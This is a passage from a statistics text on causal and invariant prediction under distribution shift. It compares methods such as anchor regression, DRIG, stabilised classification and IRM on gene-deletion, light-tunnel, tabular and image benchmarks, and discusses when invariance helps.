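The new environment is therefore a single sample in which one of the covariates has suddenly changed. In 39 prediction problems, the deleted gene was a cause of Y, by a criterion that Peters and colleagues had proposed. In another 269, it was strongly correlated with Y but not a cause.

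The pooled regression on all ten genes predicted well in the 39 causal problems, because Y responds when one of its causes changes. It predicted badly in the other 269, where the covariate changed but Y did not respond. Always predicting the average of Y worked badly in the causal problems and well in the others. The subset search gave reasonable predictions in both groups, about as good as those of a regression that used causal knowledge to keep all ten genes in the causal problems and drop the deleted gene in the others.

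Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also counted how often one method's squared error exceeded the other's by a given factor in the 269 non-causal problems. For every factor they chose, this happened to the pooled regression more often than to the subset search. However, they had selected difficult problems by requiring a very strong correlation between the deleted gene and Y. The subset search would have a smaller advantage for a forecaster who rarely meets such cases.

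The search could exclude a gene that was intact in every training sample because the training data included more than a thousand deletions of other genes. In the running model, X2 passes the test as long as d is 0 in every training hospital. Deleting another gene has the same effect as a change in d if that gene regulates the covariate without acting through Y.

The same method did no better or worse than pooling on the School data, a standard collection of pupils' exam results in which each school is an environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues think the schools may not differ enough for invariance to matter.

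### Switching off a gene that training left alone

In their 2025 work on shifts in new directions, Kostin and colleagues controlled how much of the test data came from interventions absent from training. They used measurements of 622 genes in single cells, including cells in which biologists had switched off one gene. For each of 28 target genes, the covariates were the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each prediction problem had four environments, one with untreated cells and three with a different covariate gene switched off in each.

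They trained on the untreated cells plus cells from one of the three interventions. They tested on cells from the same intervention, mixed with cells from the other two in four different proportions. In the 33 per cent mix, for example, two-thirds of the test cells had the intervention seen in training and one-third had a new one. Three training sets and four mixes give 12 comparisons for each target gene. They also varied the strength of the shift, measured by how far the test cells lay from the average untreated cell.

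With no new interventions in the test data, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors, as their guarantees suggest. Once the test data included some new interventions, both did worse than an ordinary pooled regression, and their errors rose significantly as the shifts became stronger. The worst-case robust predictor, which gives little or no weight to directions that did not shift in training, did better than both. Its lead grew with the share of new interventions, and its error stayed fairly stable under stronger shifts.

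Protection against one shift can make predictions worse than no protection at all, as a small example shows. Suppose harm Y has mean 0 and variance 1 and raises two blood markers, each equal to Y plus a shift and standard normal noise. In the first training hospital neither marker shifts, and in the second the first marker shifts by 2. A pooled regression gives the markers weights of 0.2 and 0.4. Anchor regression with a very large γ gives them weights of 0 and 0.5.

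| Predictor | New hospital: first marker shifts by 4 | New hospital: second marker shifts by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Anchor regression, very large γ | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Anchor regression moves weight from the marker that shifted in training to the one that did not. This helps if the first marker shifts again, but makes the predictor more vulnerable to a shift in the second. Something similar can happen with genes if switching off one covariate leads the method to rely on the other two.

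Real gene activity isn't necessarily linear, so the theory for linear models doesn't guarantee the good results of the worst-case robust predictor.

### The light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues used a light tunnel, a physical device that Gamella and colleagues built for testing statistical methods. A lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light shines along the tunnel past three pairs of sensors. Each pair measures infrared and visible light. The response Y is 1 if the infrared reading at the first pair is above 12,500, and 0 otherwise. The seven covariates are the three lamp settings and the readings of the second and third pairs.

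The environments differ in what happens to the third pair once Y is known. A small infrared LED above it raises its infrared reading, and turning a polariser (a filter that blocks part of the light) lowers both of its readings. In training, the researchers switched on the LED and turned the polariser only when Y = 1.

| Training environment | LED brightness when Y = 1 | Polariser angle when Y = 1 |
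|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0° |
| Second | 20 | 50° |
| Third | 8 | 20° |

With 10,000 observations from each of these environments, the infrared reading of the third pair predicted Y very well. But the reading would be misleading in a new environment that reversed the pattern, for example by switching on the LED only when Y = 0.

Kühne and colleagues prepared 49 candidate environments, including such reversals. They set up a game in which an opponent picked, for each predictor, the environment with the lowest average prediction. They varied the number of environments the opponent could choose from, between 1 and 24, always using those closest to a reference environment that resembled the training ones. The 24 included some mild reversals, but the strongest were among the other 25, so the experiment did not test them.

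They compared random forests trained on fixed sets of covariates with stabilised classification, their version of stabilised regression for yes-or-no responses. Stabilised classification chooses covariates from the data without a causal graph. It examined all 128 subsets of the seven covariates, and only the subset made up of the lamp settings and the second pair of sensors passed both its invariance test and its accuracy cutoff.

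This choice was better than the one suggested by the published description of the device. That description implies a graph in which the sensor readings are independent of one another given the lamp settings, so the stable blanket would be the lamp settings alone. But in most training environments, tests showed that readings at different positions were still dependent given the lamp settings. Kühne and colleagues suspect that a hidden confounder, such as background light, affects all the sensors. When they add it to the graph, the stable blanket becomes the lamp settings plus the second pair, which is the set the data-driven method found.

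Stabilised classification and a random forest trained on that same set tied for the lowest mean squared error once the opponent could choose from at least five environments. The forest that used only the lamp settings had a higher error than either of them in the reference environment. The forest that used all seven covariates had the highest error when the opponent had many environments to choose from, and it was the only predictor whose average prediction the opponent could change by much.

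The invariance test could not have found this set without the accuracy cutoff. The environments change only the third pair, so the other five covariates and Y have the same joint distribution in every environment. All 32 subsets of those five covariates are therefore invariant, including the empty set. Invariant causal prediction, which takes the intersection of the accepted sets, would report no covariates. The cutoff was safe to use here because the training environments had already changed the mechanism that the opponent could change.

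Search engines have faced similar manipulation outside the laboratory. Web pages can contain a "keywords" tag that visitors do not see. Site owners filled the tag with irrelevant terms to attract traffic, and Google stopped using it to rank pages. Kühne and colleagues give this as an example of a covariate that people can change without changing what it is supposed to predict.

### Causal features in tables of personal data

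In most applications, nobody knows which mechanisms differ between environments. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested whether causal features help in such cases, using 16 classification tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In one task, the model predicts whether a person has diabetes, and the domains are groups defined by race.

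They sorted the features of each task by judgement, drawing on published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. A feature counts as *causal* if it almost certainly affects the response and it is hard to argue that the response affects it. In the diabetes task these are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The *arguably causal* features include these, plus any whose effect is plausible but uncertain or may run both ways. For instance, obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can cause weight gain. Some tasks have *anti-causal* features, which are probably effects of the response, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes.

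| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Public health coverage | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained a wide range of models, including tree ensembles and neural networks. They tuned each model on data from the training domains, selected the one that was most accurate on held-out data from those domains, and then measured accuracy in the new domain.

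In all 16 tasks, models using every feature were more accurate than models using only causal features, both in the training domains and in the new one. Models using arguably causal features came second and those using strictly causal features came last, up to the margin of error. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones also improved accuracy in the new domain. The results stayed the same when Nastl and Hardt reclassified single features to check for mistakes in their sorting.

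Special-purpose methods didn't help either. Eight of the tasks had at least two training domains with enough data for methods such as IRM, which typically did about as well as standard models trained on the causal or arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causes in data, including invariant causal prediction, either failed to run or found feature sets that did no better than the arguably causal features.

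Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory, because its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. They argue that advocates of causal methods should now provide real benchmark data sets where the methods succeed.

### Objections to the comparison

One explanation for these results is that the shifts were mild. In world A, the full set {X1, X2} also predicts better than the parent X1 alone when the shift in d is small. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only after a strong shift.

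Mild shifts cannot explain all of the results, though. Nastl and Hardt also measured the *shift gap*, the difference between a model's accuracy in the new domain and in the training domains. Models with all the features lost less accuracy than models with only causal features. If the causal features were an invariant set, one would expect the opposite, as in world A. This suggests that some causes were missing from the data. The gap is not a clean test of invariance, however, because even an invariant predictor loses accuracy in a domain with more hard-to-predict cases. Features that Nastl and Hardt did not class as causal could play the same role as the rough frailty score in the earlier example, which improved the predictions without being a cause of harm.

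*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines income, public health coverage and voting, the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage. It uses Nastl and Hardt's published estimates of how much each feature's relationship with the response changes between domains. Many of the largest changes were for features classed as causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with vision or memory in the coverage task. For many non-causal features, the relationship changed little or not at all.

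This pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if the causes were invariant. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that some features were wrongly classed as causal or that there were unmeasured confounders. They also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether each feature was stable before including it. On this view, the experiments show that the assumptions behind causal prediction failed in these data, but give little evidence about how well causal predictors do when the assumptions hold.

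Machlanski and colleagues support this with a simulation. The response is

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, b is a list of weights, the noise has variance 1, and s is 1 in training. Suppose that r is independent of x and that b·r has mean 0 and variance 1. A regression on x alone then has a squared error of 2, whether s is 1 or −1. A regression on all the features has an error of 1 if s stays at 1, and an error of 5 if s becomes −1. Machlanski and colleagues found this ordering in their simulation too. As a structural equation, however, the formula would make r a cause of y and the change in s a change to the mechanism of y. The simulation therefore shows what happens when an association reverses, but it does not model how an effect of y would come to do so.

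The experiment is also limited evidence about invariant predictors in general, because Nastl and Hardt compared all features with causal ones, and an invariant set can contain effects of the response. In the light tunnel, the best set contained sensor readings that were not causes of the response. Machlanski and colleagues warn that restricting a model to causes throws away useful information when the task is to infer an illness from its symptoms. They add that a cause measured with a lot of noise may be less useful than a non-causal feature measured well.

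Reddy and colleagues cite benchmarks on tabular data in which standard methods match or beat IRM and similar methods. One suspected reason is that most covariates in tabular data are causes of the response. To check this, they simulated data and varied the share of causes among 50 covariates from none to all. The standard methods still came closest to the best accuracy achieved in the new environment, so the share of causes doesn't seem to explain their lead.

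### Image benchmarks

Earlier research on images found a similar result. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a set of image data sets and a common procedure for comparing domain-generalisation methods. One of the data sets, PACS, has pictures of the same seven classes in several styles, such as photographs and art paintings. A modeller trains on all styles but one and tests on the one left out. According to Nastl and Hardt, none of the methods compared, which included IRM, systematically beat the pooled predictor.

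Results since then have been mixed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) proposes a method that uses independence conditions from a causal graph. On real data, its average accuracy across domains was about the same as its competitors', but its accuracy in the worst domain was higher than all of theirs. Most guarantees for invariant predictors concern the worst case, so a benchmark that reports only averages can miss this kind of advantage.

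The same work also found that choosing models by how well they satisfied the independence conditions gave better results than the usual approach of choosing them by validation accuracy. If the validation data come from the training domains, validation accuracy favours any feature that predicts well there, whether or not it is stable. For IRM, this tends to favour a small penalty weight λ, which makes the result close to the pooled predictor.

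Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, also start from the finding that the pooled predictor can compete with most elaborate methods under a rigorous evaluation protocol. When they held out art paintings in PACS, the pooled network's features still separated the pictures by style, while a penalty that made the content and style features independent of each other mixed the styles together. Their full method also creates artificial domains by randomly changing the style of the features during training, and they report that it compares well with the best existing methods on DomainBed. The artificial domains may help by adding shifts that the training domains lack, as long as changing a picture's style doesn't change its class.

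### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

A benchmark can reward an invariant predictor only if the new domain changes the unstable relationships enough to hurt the others. The running model shows how much depends on this. In world A, three predictors have these squared errors:

| Predictor | Training | New hospital, d = 0.5 | New hospital, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4·X1 + 1/4·X2 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.19 |
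| (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 2.75 |

With d = 0.5, the predictor that is best in training is also best in the new hospital, and the invariant predictor comes last. With d = 3, the order is reversed. A researcher whose benchmark contained only hospitals like the first would conclude that invariance is useless and that the best way to improve accuracy elsewhere is to improve it in training. When accuracy in the new domain rises with accuracy in the training domains, researchers call the pattern *accuracy on the line*.

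Machlanski and colleagues make the same point about the strength of the shift. They cite, for example, 2024 work by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo on *spurious correlation reversal*, a condition on how far the unstable correlations must change. The coloured digits in earlier sections meet such a condition by design, so success on them does not show that reversals are common in natural images.

A benchmark without strong shifts is still informative for modellers whose new environments resemble the test domains, and they would be right to use all the features. It is less informative about a rare environment with a strong reversal, which may not appear in any of its domains. Measuring protection against such cases requires test domains where researchers know that an unstable relationship has changed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* calls for more real data sets of this kind.

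### Which conditions held

The methods did best when the mechanism that changed in the new environment had also changed during training. The table lists what changed in each experiment and the result.

| Data | What changed in the new environment | Had it changed in training? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast, a cause of Y deleted | A cause of Y | Not directly | Pooled regression did well, and the subset search did reasonably well |
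| Yeast, a non-cause deleted | A covariate that does not affect Y | Not directly, but possibly through other genes | The subset search made fewer large errors than pooled regression |
| Single cells, familiar intervention | One covariate gene | Yes | Anchor regression and DRIG did best |
| Single cells, some new interventions | Other covariate genes | No | Both did worse than pooled regression, and the worst-case robust predictor did best |
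| Light tunnel | The third pair of sensors | Yes | The stable blanket did best, and all covariates did worst under large changes |
| Tabular tasks | Unknown | Unknown | All features did best |
| Image benchmarks | Mostly style, by amounts that nobody controlled | Unknown | The pooled predictor matched most methods |

The light tunnel also met the condition that the environment must not act on Y, because the device measured Y before anything else changed. The yeast and single-cell experiments intervened on covariate genes, so Y could change only through other genes or an intervention's side effects.

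The diabetes task has no such protection. Its domains are groups defined by race, and its four causal features leave out many causes of diabetes, such as diet and access to care, that may differ between groups. So the distribution of diabetes given those four features can differ between groups even if the biology is the same in each. The set that Nastl and Hardt class as causal would then not be invariant, and some features outside that set can partly make up for the missing causes.
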